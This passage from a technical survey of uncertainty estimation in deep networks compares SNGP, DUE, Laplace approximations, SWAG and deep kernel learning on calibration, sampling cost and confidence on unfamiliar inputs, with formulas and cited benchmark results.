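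Liu and colleagues tested whether SNGP needs both spectral normalisation and a Gaussian process layer. On uncorrupted CIFAR-100 test images, the ECE was 0.085 for an ordinary network, 0.098 with spectral normalisation alone, 0.064 with the Gaussian process layer alone, and 0.025 with both. On CIFAR-10, either part alone gave a slightly higher ECE than the ordinary network, and only the combination gave a lower one.

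### What distance preservation guarantees

The mathematical guarantee is weak for deep networks because its bounds multiply across blocks. The table gives them for 12 residual blocks.

| Limit on each correction, $\alpha$ | Smallest possible change in distance | Largest possible change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 0.28 | × 3.1 |
| 0.5 | × 0.0002 | × 130 |
| 0.9 | × 0.000000000001 | × 2,200 |
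| 1 | × 0 | × 4,096 |

These are worst cases, and a trained network may preserve distances much better. But the lower bound already allows complete collapse at $\alpha = 1$, and the theorem gives no lower bound at $c = 3$, the limit van Amersfoort and colleagues set for CIFAR-10 because it was the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. They also found that batch normalisation, which SNGP leaves unconstrained, can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12. DUE constrains batch normalisation too, but not the layers that reduce an image's resolution, which are not bi-Lipschitz. Van Amersfoort and colleagues accordingly say that DUE's uncertainty is not guaranteed to be correct, so the case for both SNGP and DUE rests on experiments.

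Compression also limits how well the features can distinguish images. DUE's network reduces the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image to 640 features, and any continuous function that does this must give some different images the same features. Liu and colleagues argue that a network can still approximately preserve distances after a large reduction in dimension. This is plausible if real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, but an unfamiliar image may differ from the training images in a way that the network discards.

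Even if the network preserved distances perfectly, they would sometimes be the wrong distances, because spectral normalisation controls distances between pixel values. A small tumour changes few pixels on a scan, while a brighter exposure changes nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together usually lead the network to preserve differences in meaning, but this is an expectation about trained networks and does not follow from the theorem. The variance also depends on the length-scale. If training makes it 30 times longer, features that were 3 length-scales from the data are only 0.1 length-scales away, and the variance falls from 0.9999 to 0.01.

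Distance from the training data is only one source of uncertainty. An ambiguous digit may resemble many training examples and still lie near the boundary between two classes. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer paper on SNGP, treats distance from the data and distance from the boundary as equally important and notes that SNGP's predictions combine them.

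Liu and colleagues work out how far confidence should fall with distance by assuming the worst case, in which an input outside the training domain could have any label. The best prediction is then a weighted average of the model's own probabilities and equal probabilities for all classes, where the weight on the model's probabilities is the chance that the input belongs to the domain. With ten classes, a model confidence of 0.9 and a 30% chance that the input belongs, confidence should be $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$. This rule suits a picture from an unseen class but not a blurred photograph of a known one, where confidence should still match accuracy.

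## How are samples turned into a prediction, and at what cost?

KFAC-Laplace and SWAG provide a distribution over weights, and SV-DKL provides one over functions. To classify a photograph with any of them, the usual approach is to draw $S$ models from the distribution $q$, compute the class probabilities under each model, and average the probabilities:

$$\hat{p}_k(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_k(x, w_s), \qquad w_s \sim q(w).$$

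The prediction is a Monte Carlo estimate of the Bayesian model average, so it must average the sampled models' probabilities, not their logits. Suppose one model outputs a logit of 0 and another outputs 8 for the same input in a two-class problem. Their probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9997, which average to 0.75. Averaging the logits instead gives 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.982 and hides most of the disagreement.

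### What each method draws

KFAC-Laplace samples a weight matrix for each layer, while SWAG samples all the weights as one long vector. Each draw gives a complete new network, so $S$ samples require $S$ forward passes per input. SWAG also has to correct the batch-normalisation statistics of every sampled network. Last-layer Laplace and SV-DKL sample only the part of the model after the feature extractor, so they run the feature extractor, which takes most of the computation, once per input.

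| Method | What it draws | Network passes per input |
|---|---|---|
| KFAC-Laplace, all layers | A weight matrix for each layer | $S$ |
| SWAG | A vector of all the weights | $S$ |
| MultiSWAG with $M$ training runs | $S$ weight vectors per run | $M \times S$ |
| Last-layer Laplace | The last weight matrix, or the logits | 1 |
| SV-DKL | Function values at fixed features | 1 |

### How many samples are enough?

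If the probability of a class has standard deviation $\sigma$ across the posterior, the average of $S$ independent draws has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{S}$. Because a probability lies between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is at most 0.5, which occurs when half the models give 0 and half give 1. With 30 samples, the standard error is at most $0.5/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.09$. Halving it takes four times as many samples. Daxberger and colleagues describe 10 or 20 samples as standard practice, for which the limits are 0.16 and 0.11.

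The error is usually well below the limit on familiar inputs. In the introduction's example, three networks gave "cat" probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 for the familiar photograph and 0.98, 0.55 and 0.12 for the unfamiliar one. If the posterior has the same spread as these values, 30 samples give standard errors of 0.003 and 0.06 respectively. The estimate is noisiest where the models disagree, so a sample size that looks adequate on familiar data may be too small under shift.

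Too few samples also make the prediction overconfident. The estimate of each class probability is unbiased, but confidence is the largest of these estimates, and sampling noise makes the largest too high on average. If half the models assign probability 1 to one class and the other half assign it to another, the correct confidence is 0.5, but the expected confidence is 1 with one sample, 0.62 with ten and 0.57 with 30.

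### Why averaging lowers confidence

A logit of 4 in a two-class problem gives a probability of 0.982. If the logit instead has a Gaussian distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 4, a draw one standard deviation above the mean, at 8, raises the probability by only 0.018 because it was already close to 1, while a draw one standard deviation below, at 0, lowers it by 0.48. The average probability over all draws is therefore lower than 0.982.

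The probit approximation estimates this average without sampling. It relies on the close resemblance between the logistic curve and a rescaled Gaussian cumulative distribution, which has an exact average under a Gaussian. For a logit with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the result is

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa\mu}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}.$$

With $\mu = 4$ and $v = 16$, $\kappa$ is 0.37 and the probability is 0.815. The exact average is about 0.82. Smaller standard deviations have a much weaker effect. A standard deviation of 2 gives 0.924, and 1 gives 0.967. In the earlier one-weight Laplace example, where the logit has a mean of 2.18 and a standard deviation of 0.31, confidence falls only from 0.898 to 0.895.

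A method can correct overconfidence under shift only if its logits spread out more on shifted inputs. In a two-class problem where the logits are distributed symmetrically around their mean, averaging the sampled predictions never changes the predicted class, so it can improve calibration but not accuracy.

### What disagreement among samples measures

The samples contain more information than their average, because they allow the split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty described in the introduction. With $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ for the entropy and $p^{(s)}$ for the probabilities from sample $s$, the two parts are the expected entropy and the mutual information:

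$$\underbrace{H(\hat{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\bigl(p^{(s)}\bigr)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

The mutual information $I$ is the amount that knowing which model was drawn would, on average, reduce uncertainty about the label. It is zero if all the models give the same probabilities. For the two photographs, with natural logarithms, the split is:

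| Photograph | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (0.99, 0.97, 0.95) | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.005 |
| Unfamiliar (0.98, 0.55, 0.12) | 0.688 | 0.384 | 0.304 |

The total entropy is about five times as high for the unfamiliar photograph, but the mutual information is about 60 times as high. This is why researchers often use mutual information to detect unfamiliar inputs.

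However, disagreement measures only the spread of the approximate posterior at that input. If every draw uses the same misleading features, as in last-layer Laplace, the mutual information can be close to zero on an input unlike anything in the training data. The estimate also can't exceed $\log S$, where $S$ is the number of samples. With ten samples the limit is 2.3, while predictions over 100 classes can have an entropy of up to 4.6.

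Immer and colleagues split variance in a similar way for a small network on two-dimensional data, using a linearised form of Laplace. The variance within each model's prediction was large along the boundary between the classes, and the variance due to disagreement between models was large away from the data, as one would hope.

### When sampled weights predict badly

Predicting with weights sampled from a Laplace posterior can be much less accurate than predicting with the MAP weights. Immer and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and fitted a KFAC-Laplace posterior to it, using the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) for the curvature. Accuracy fell from 80.9% with the MAP network to 21.7% when they averaged predictions over sampled networks. The NLL of the averaged predictions was 2.11, only slightly better than the 2.30 from giving all ten classes equal probability.

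Their two-weight classifier, described earlier, shows how this can happen. Its logit is $5\tanh(wx + b)$, and the data require a positive slope $w$. The Laplace Gaussian wrongly includes negative slopes, which give the wrong class almost everywhere.

For example, let the trained slope be 1 and $b$ be 0, and take an input $x = 3$, well inside the positive class. The trained model gives a logit of 4.98, or a probability of 0.993. A draw with slope −1 gives a logit of −4.98, so the probability falls to 0.007. The curvature at the trained slope does not indicate this drop, because tanh is nearly flat there and small changes in $w$ barely affect the logit.

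Linearised prediction avoids such reversals. It replaces the network with its first-order expansion around the MAP weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x, w) = f(x, w^*) + J(x)\,(w - w^*),$$

where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. In the example, the derivative with respect to $w$ is 0.148. The draw with slope −1 changes the logit by $0.148 \times (-2) = -0.30$, which leaves a logit of 4.68 and a probability of 0.991. The expansion is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of the image.

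This is the same linearised model whose exact curvature is the GGN. The CIFAR-10 results of Immer and colleagues separate the effect of the prediction rule from the effect of the posterior. "Damped" refers to the narrower posterior of Ritter and colleagues. AUROC measures how well the prediction's entropy distinguishes CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers.

| Prediction | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
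|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | 80.9% | 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.79 |
| Original network, sampled weights | 21.7% | 2.114 | 0.095 | 0.69 |
| Original network, sampled weights, damped | 80.8% | 0.588 | 0.052 | 0.78 |
| Linearised network, same posterior as the second row | 81.4% | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.84 |
| Linearised network as a Gaussian process | 81.0% | 0.555 | 0.017 | 0.82 |

Linearisation restored the accuracy and gave the best detection of house numbers, but its ECE was worse than the MAP network's. The last row is for the same linearised model, treated as a Gaussian process over the logits and built from 3,200 training images. Its calibration was much better, which Immer and colleagues attribute to its not needing the Kronecker approximation.

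On smaller tabular data sets, linearised prediction beat weight sampling at every prior precision tested, so poor tuning does not explain why sampling did worse. However, linearised prediction did not always beat the MAP network. On a data set of handwritten digits, the NLL was 0.094 for the MAP network, 0.250 for the linearised model and 0.875 for sampled weights.

SWAG doesn't use the GGN, so the argument for linearising doesn't apply to it. It fits its Gaussian to weights that SGD reached during training, and Maddox and colleagues average the original network's predictions over weights sampled from that Gaussian.

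### A Gaussian over the logits

Linearisation has a second benefit. Under the Laplace posterior, $w$ is Gaussian with mean $w^*$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The linearised logits are a constant plus a linear function of $w$, so they are Gaussian too:

$$f(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(f(x, w^*),\; J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top\bigr).$$

This turns an average over millions of weights into an average over $K$ logits. For regression with Gaussian noise, the predictive variance is the output variance plus the noise variance, so no further averaging is needed. Classification still requires averaging the softmax over the Gaussian over the logits.

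The last layer gives a particularly simple covariance. There the logits are $W\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector. If the precision is a single Kronecker product $A \otimes G$, the covariance of the logits is

$$\bigl(\phi(x)^\top A^{-1} \phi(x)\bigr)\, G^{-1}.$$

Only the number in brackets depends on the image. It is large when the features point in directions that were rare in training, and it scales the variance of every logit by the same factor.

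With all layers included, the Jacobian is the main computational burden. Computing it takes one backward pass per class. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and 100 classes, it contains 1.1 billion numbers for a single image. Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-Based Inference for Large Linear Models with Application to Linearised Laplace*, avoid building it. They draw a weight deviation $\zeta$ from the posterior centred on zero and compute $J(x)\zeta$ directly, which takes about as much computation as a forward pass. The amount of computation then depends on the number of samples instead of the number of classes. They used 64 samples for 100 classes and 90 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

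### Three ways to average the softmax

Monte Carlo integration draws logits from the Gaussian, applies the softmax to each draw and averages the results. It accounts for all the covariances between logits and converges to the exact average as the number of samples grows. Once the Gaussian is known, extra draws need no network passes, so even thousands of them take little compute when there are few classes.

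The multi-class version of the probit approximation needs no draws. It rescales each logit by its own variance and applies the softmax once:

$$p_k \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\mu_k}{\sqrt{1 + \pi \Sigma_{kk}/8}}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the logits. If all the logits have the same variance, the formula is equivalent to temperature scaling with a temperature that depends on the input. A variance of 16 gives a temperature of 2.7. If the variances differ, the predicted class can change. For example, a logit of 4 with variance 16 shrinks to 1.48, while a logit of 3 with no variance stays at 3 and becomes the larger of the two.

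The probit approximation can be inaccurate because it ignores covariances between logits. Suppose two logits have means of 4 and 0 and both have a variance of 16. The approximation gives the first class a probability of 0.815, whatever their covariance. If the two logits always rise and fall together, their difference is always 4 and the correct probability is 0.982. If they move in exactly opposite directions, the correct probability is about 0.69.

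The Laplace bridge converts the Gaussian over logits into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks* (2020) applied it to neural networks to avoid repeated sampling. The Dirichlet has one positive parameter per class:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{\Sigma_{kk}}\left(1 - \frac{2}{K} + \frac{e^{\mu_k}}{K^2}\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-\mu_l}\right).$$

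The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the sum of all the parameters. As *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) points out, this conversion also ignores the covariances between logits. Its advantage is that it gives a full distribution over the probabilities, which shows how uncertain they are.

With the bridge, however, more uncertainty doesn't always lower confidence. If all the logits have the same variance, increasing it spreads out the Dirichlet distribution but doesn't change its mean, because the variance cancels when the parameters are divided by their sum. With two classes and mean logits of 2 and −2, the predicted probability of the first class is 0.982 however large the variance is.

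Daxberger and colleagues compared three ways of making predictions on small image data sets: the probit approximation, Monte Carlo sampling and the Laplace bridge. For last-layer Laplace, the probit approximation gave the best balance of quality and computation, and it is their library's default. Monte Carlo was sometimes better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs but took more computation. The Laplace bridge took the same computation as probit and typically did worse.

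### When the less accurate average scores better

Antorán and colleagues compared Monte Carlo and probit on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. Both used the same trained network and the same posterior over all its weights, so only the averaging step differed. On ordinary test images, Monte Carlo had the higher log-likelihood, close to that of a deep ensemble, while probit overestimated the uncertainty. On corrupted images, this extra uncertainty helped, and probit had the higher log-likelihood.

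Monte Carlo remained better on ordinary images at every number of samples tested. Probit gained less from additional samples because it only has to estimate a variance for each logit.

Monte Carlo computes the average more accurately than probit, since it approaches the exact value for the given posterior. Probit probably scored better under corruption because the posterior was too narrow for corrupted images and probit's error happened to compensate. The size of that error may be specific to this study, because the formula in its appendix multiplies the variances by $\pi/2$ instead of the usual $\pi/8$. If the experiments used that formula, confidence would drop further. For a logit with mean 4 and standard deviation 4, the probability would be 0.69 instead of 0.815.

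Regardless of these results, Monte Carlo is required when a decision depends on several predictions at once, such as whether two scans are both healthy. The probability that both are healthy depends on whether the model's errors on the two scans tend to occur together, and the probit approximation discards this information. Antorán and colleagues tested such joint predictions on groups of ten CIFAR-100 images, each group made by repeating two distinct images. The joint log-likelihood, where higher is better, was −4.9 for linearised KFAC-Laplace, −5.1 for their own sampling method, −6.9 for a deep ensemble and −14.0 for the MAP network. The ensemble was the best of the four on single images.

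### Measured running times

Daxberger and colleagues timed several methods relative to an ordinary MAP network. SWAG took almost twice as long to train and, with the 30 samples its inventors recommend, more than ten times as long to make predictions. Deep ensembles took two to five times as long for both training and prediction. Last-layer Laplace with the probit approximation added almost no time to either.

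The comparison uses each method's recommended settings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of posterior. SWAG would be faster with fewer samples, but its average would be noisier. KFAC-Laplace over all layers would also need many passes if it sampled whole networks. Most of the advantage of last-layer Laplace comes from running the network only once. SV-DKL, which this test did not include, also runs the network once.

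Fitting can also take a long time. On CIFAR-100, one round of tuning the prior precision took 45 minutes with Antorán and colleagues' method, using two samples on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 20 minutes for KFAC. On ImageNet, each round of their method took about 26 hours on a TPU, Google's machine-learning processor.

### Predicting without sampling the weights

Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, apply Laplace's method directly to the predictive distribution. For a new input $x$ and a candidate answer $\hat{y}$, the predictive density is a ratio of two integrals:

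$$p(\hat{y} \mid x, D) = \frac{\int p(\hat{y} \mid x, w)\, p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw}{\int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw}.$$

The numerator is the marginal likelihood of a data set that includes the candidate as an extra example. The Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation (SSLA) uses the model's own prediction as $\hat{y}$, adds it to the training data and refits the model. Let $w^*$ and $\tilde{w}$ be the weights before and after refitting, and $H$ and $\tilde{H}$ the corresponding curvature matrices. Approximating both integrals with a Gaussian gives

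$$\log p(\hat{y} \mid x, D) \approx \log\frac{p(\hat{y} \mid x, \tilde{w})\, p(D \mid \tilde{w})\, p(\tilde{w})}{p(D \mid w^*)\, p(w^*)} - \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\tilde{H}|}{|H|}.$$

A prediction is uncertain if adding it to the data changes the curvature a lot, which happens when the existing data contain little information about that input. The calculation needs no random draws, but refitting for each new input is slow, so Rodemann and colleagues limited SSLA to fewer than 500 observations in their tests on real data. Their faster version, ASSLA, keeps the original weights and updates only the curvature.

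Skipping the refit can make the predictions too narrow. In regression with fixed Gaussian noise, the curvature that a new example adds under the Gauss-Newton approximation is the same for every candidate answer, so it cancels when ASSLA's densities are normalised, leaving only the noise variance. If the noise has variance 1 and uncertainty about the weights adds 3, the correct standard deviation is 2, but ASSLA's would be 1.

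The tests, all on regression, show this tendency. On simulated data with varying noise, nominal 95% intervals contained 76% of the true values with ASSLA, 88% to 92% with SSLA and 100% with ordinary Laplace. On eight real data sets, ASSLA had a lower NLL than ordinary Laplace on seven, mostly because the Laplace intervals were much too wide. On the eighth, a small set of blood tests for liver disorders, ASSLA's 95% intervals contained only 49% of the true values, compared with 91% for ordinary Laplace. Rodemann and colleagues warn that neither SSLA nor ASSLA is guaranteed to be reliable under severe dataset shift, and they recommend combining them with a separate shift detector.

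## What happens to confidence far from the training data?

A standard neural network can become more confident as an input moves away from the training data. Averaging over a posterior reduces this overconfidence, but guarantees have been proven only for a narrow case. In other cases, the size of the reduction depends on which weights or functions the posterior leaves uncertain.

### Why ReLU networks grow more confident

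A ReLU unit either passes its input through or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, each logit is a linear function of the network's input plus a constant. A ReLU network has finitely many units, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own linear function.

Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\delta$ moves it along a straight ray away from the origin. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the ray eventually enters, and never leaves, a region where each logit changes at a constant rate. The gap between the largest logit and the others then grows without limit, so confidence tends to 1. This holds for almost every input, provided no two classes have the same slopes within a region, which they consider a very weak condition.

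Suppose the gap between two logits is $2\delta$ when the input is scaled by a factor of $\delta$. Confidence is then 0.88 at the original input, 0.98 at twice its size and 0.99995 at five times its size. Temperature scaling can't stop confidence from approaching 1 as the input grows, because dividing the gap by a fixed number only slows its growth.

An RBF network, by contrast, assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the training data. It computes each logit as a weighted sum of terms $e^{-\gamma d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance to a training example, so every term approaches zero as the distances grow. Hein and colleagues calculate how far an input must be from the training data for the probabilities to be nearly equal. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and weights that differ by at most 100 in total between any two classes, every class probability is within 0.01 of 0.1 once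 the nearest training example is 2.64 away.

The theorem about ReLU networks requires input values that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, as Hein and colleagues point out, and it gives no information about a network's confidence on an unfamiliar one. It is more relevant to measurements without a fixed range, such as a blood-test result that is 1,000 times too large because someone entered it in the wrong unit.

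### Averaging gives a limit below 1

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed what happens when the weights have a Gaussian distribution. They used the linearised network, whose logit is Gaussian. Along the ray, the mean of the logit eventually grows in proportion to $\delta$. The derivatives of the logit with respect to the weights grow in proportion to $\delta$ too, and so does its standard deviation. If the mean is $m\delta$ and the standard deviation is $s\delta$, the probit approximation replaces the logit with

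$$\frac{m\delta}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2\delta^2/8}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{m}{s}\sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}} \approx 1.6\,\frac{m}{s}.$$

The growth of the mean and the growth of the standard deviation cancel, which leaves a finite number and therefore a confidence below 1. With both slopes equal to 1, the limit is $1/(1 + e^{-1.6})$, or about 0.83:

| Input multiplied by | Confidence of the MAP network | Confidence after averaging |
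|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Far from the data, each model drawn from the Gaussian gives a probability close to 0 or 1, so the average is the share of models that predict the positive class. A Gaussian variable whose mean equals its standard deviation is positive 84% of the time, so the exact limit is 0.84, slightly above the probit approximation.

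The theorem covers ReLU networks with two classes, a linearised prediction and the probit approximation. The Gaussian can come from any method and can cover all the weights or only those of the last layer, hence "just a bit" Bayesian. For a last layer with mean weights $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the bound is

$$\lim_{\delta \to \infty} \text{confidence}(\delta x) \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

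where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction where the Gaussian is narrowest.

### Why the bound does not guarantee low confidence

A limit below 1 can still be very close to 1. If the standard deviation grows only a fifth as fast as the mean, the limit is 0.9997. The bound can be even higher because it uses the smallest variance in any direction. For a weight vector of length 10 and a smallest standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is about $10^{-69}$ below 1.

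Scaling up a familiar input is a particularly hard case, because confidence can rise as the input moves away from the training data. In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that most layers add), doubling the input doubles the logit for every setting of the weights, so the ratio of the logit's mean to its standard deviation stays the same at every scale. Suppose a training photograph has a mean logit of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a confidence of 0.98. Scaling up the photograph without limit raises the confidence towards 0.999997.

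A wider posterior lowers the limit. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence under a Laplace posterior falls as the prior variance rises. Confidence on familiar data falls too, so they chose a variance that gave good predictions on validation images and high-entropy predictions on images of random noise.

The two-class tests used noise images multiplied by 100. For two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes, average confidence on this noise was 98.9% for the MAP network, 97.6% with temperature scaling and 50.6% with last-layer Laplace. Last-layer Laplace also lowered average confidence on ordinary test images from 96.3% to 76.4%, which is underconfident unless accuracy is also as low as 76%.

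The theorem does not extend to more than two classes, but Kristiadi and colleagues also tested that case. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, except in one row, where the networks were trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The last-layer and KFAC columns both show results for Laplace posteriors.

| Test images | MAP | Last-layer | KFAC, all layers | SV-DKL |
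|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | 97.1% | 92.8% | 86.5% | 97.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 62.5% | 45.9% | 43.0% | 50.6% |
| Photographs of scenes (LSUN) | 74.5% | 57.4% | 47.6% | 77.9% |
| Noise × 2,000 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% | 56.5% |
| Noise × 2,000, trained on MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% | 58.6% |

On MNIST, last-layer Laplace still gave almost certain predictions for the scaled noise, even though tuning had rewarded uncertainty on unscaled noise. KFAC-Laplace was more consistent on noise, but no average confidence was close to 10%, the ideal for ten classes.

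A method can lower confidence on unfamiliar images without getting better at detecting them. KFAC-Laplace lowered confidence on house numbers by almost 20 percentage points, but it also lowered confidence on CIFAR-10 by more than 10. Its AUROC for telling the two apart was 0.948, compared with 0.958 for the MAP network.

### Making uncertainty grow faster

Confidence settles at a constant because the variance of the logit grows with the square of the distance, just fast enough to offset the growth of the mean. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) makes the variance grow faster by adding a zero-mean Gaussian process to each logit. The variance of this process is almost zero near the training data and grows with the cube of the distance. If the variance in the unit-slope example were $\delta^3$ instead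 of $\delta^2$, confidence would be 0.62 at $\delta = 10$ and 0.54 at $\delta = 100$. The paper proves that confidence falls to $1/K$ for any number of classes $K$, again with a linearised network and the probit approximation.

This repair had little effect on realistic photographs. Kristiadi and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured how many unfamiliar ones also passed. For CIFAR-10, adding the Gaussian process to last-layer Laplace lowered this rate only from 29.8% to 29.6% when they tuned the process on familiar images alone. Tuning it on synthetic noise images as well lowered the rate to 24.2%, but made calibration on familiar images slightly worse. For MNIST, the rate fell from 24.8% to 3.9% without tuning on noise images.

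### SWAG and deep kernels

SWAG also uses a Gaussian over the weights, so the theorem applies to its linearised predictions. However, SWAG's variance lies mostly in directions that training explored. If one weight never moved during collection, the smallest variance is zero and the bound is 1, which does not limit confidence at all. SWAG normally samples whole networks instead of linearising, but far from the data its confidence is still roughly the share of sampled networks that agree. If the logits there depend mainly on weights that barely moved, nearly all the networks will agree. Maddox and colleagues do report good detection of unfamiliar inputs, so this overconfidence need not occur on every test set.

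Deep kernel learning with an RBF kernel returns to its prior when an input's features are several length-scales from those of the training data. If every class has the same zero-mean prior, the averaged class probabilities are then equal. Feature collapse can keep the features of unfamiliar inputs too close to the training features for this to happen. In tests by Kristiadi and colleagues, SV-DKL was more confident than the MAP network on scene photographs, which suggests that many of the photographs' features lay close to those of CIFAR-10 images.

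The table compares the three methods and gives the status of each claim. "Observed" refers to the CIFAR-10 results above.

| Input | KFAC-Laplace | SWAG | SV-DKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Confidence below the MAP network's (observed) | Confidence close to the averaged network's (inferred) | Confidence close to the MAP network's (observed) |
| Mildly corrupted | Falls if the corruption activates units that were rarely active in training (inferred) | Falls if the prediction depends on weights that moved late in training (inferred) | Falls if the features move away from familiar ones (inferred) |
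| Unrelated photograph | Well below the MAP network's (observed) | Can stay high if the sampled networks agree (inferred) | Lower on house numbers, higher on scenes (observed) |
| Scaled up without limit | Limit below 1 for two classes, linearised (proved) | Same limit if every direction has some variance (proved), but possibly very close to 1 (inferred) | Returns to the prior if the features move far enough (proved) |

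None of these mechanisms makes confidence match accuracy on mildly corrupted images. They respond to unusual features or weights, but blurring can make a photograph harder to classify without producing either.

### Gaps between clusters of data

An input can also be unfamiliar because it lies between groups of training examples. A model trained on patients under 30 and over 60 should be less certain about a patient of 45. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested this on regression by comparing linearised Laplace with mean-field variational inference, which fits a Gaussian that treats every weight as independent.

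On a one-dimensional curve with two clusters of points, the mean-field method gave about the same uncertainty in the gap between the clusters as at the data. Linearised Laplace and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo both gave higher uncertainty in the gap. All three methods used the same networks and prior, so the mean-field approximation caused the overconfidence.

Correlations between weights make the difference. Take three ReLU units that combine into a triangular bump:

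$$h(x) = \max(0, x+1) - 2\max(0, x) + \max(0, x-1).$$

The bump is 1 at $x = 0$ and zero outside the interval from −1 to 1. Suppose the data lie outside this interval and the posterior multiplies the whole bump by a random number with variance 1. The three output weights then vary together, and the output has variance 1 in the middle of the gap and zero at the data. If the weights keep the same variances but become independent, the output variance is still 1 at $x = 0$ but rises to 26 at $x = 2$, where there are data. Reducing the variance at $x = 2$ requires shrinking the variances of the individual weights, which also removes the uncertainty in the gap.

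Foong and colleagues prove that the variance of the output is a convex function of the input for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, fixed input weights and independent output weights. The variance between two points therefore can't exceed the larger of its values at those points.

They also looked for the effect in real data by sorting each of several tabular data sets by one input variable, training on the lowest and highest thirds, and testing on the middle third. On the *energy* and *naval* data sets, the MAP network and the mean-field method failed badly. The MAP network's average test log-likelihood was dozens or hundreds of units below that of linearised Laplace. Linearised Laplace was the only method that did well on ordinary test sets and avoided such failures on the middle thirds.

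The evidence for KFAC-Laplace is less direct, because Foong and colleagues used the full Gauss-Newton matrix and left KFAC for later work. Their networks were small and used tanh units, because ReLUs caused problems with linearisation. KFAC keeps correlations within a layer, which is enough to produce the bump, but discards those between layers. Foong and colleagues also found more uncertainty in the gap when they used ReLU features with exact Bayesian regression on the output weights, which is the same as last-layer Laplace for one output and constant noise. SWAG can represent the necessary correlations only if the output weights happened to move in the right combination during training.

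*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) extends the comparison to five-dimensional inputs. Exact inference in the infinitely wide limit of the network gave higher uncertainty between two clusters of training data than at them. The mean-field method and dropout did not reproduce this increase, and were often more confident between the clusters than at them.

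### Does the curvature help to detect unfamiliar images?

A Laplace posterior is supposed to detect unfamiliar inputs through the curvature of the loss, which shows which weights the data determine. *Unveiling Empirical Pathologies of Laplace Approximation for Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2024) compares three ordinary last-layer posteriors, based on KFAC, the full generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) and the empirical Fisher, with one that ignores curvature and gives every last-layer weight the same variance, $1/\lambda$. All four use ResNet-18 networks, three random seeds and a prior precision tuned by marginal likelihood.

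The table shows AUROC in percent on OpenOOD, a benchmark that divides OOD images into "near" ones, which resemble the training data, and "far" ones. The softmax row uses the ordinary network's confidence.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 | 83.34 | 90.13 |
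| KFAC | 88.02 | 90.73 | 80.30 | 77.77 | 81.73 | 88.94 |
| GGN | 88.94 | 91.54 | 81.44 | 80.00 | 81.84 | 89.39 |
| Empirical Fisher | 89.54 | 92.09 | 81.66 | 80.17 | 81.86 | 89.45 |
| Prior only | 90.01 | 92.50 | 81.45 | 80.79 | 81.88 | 89.45 |

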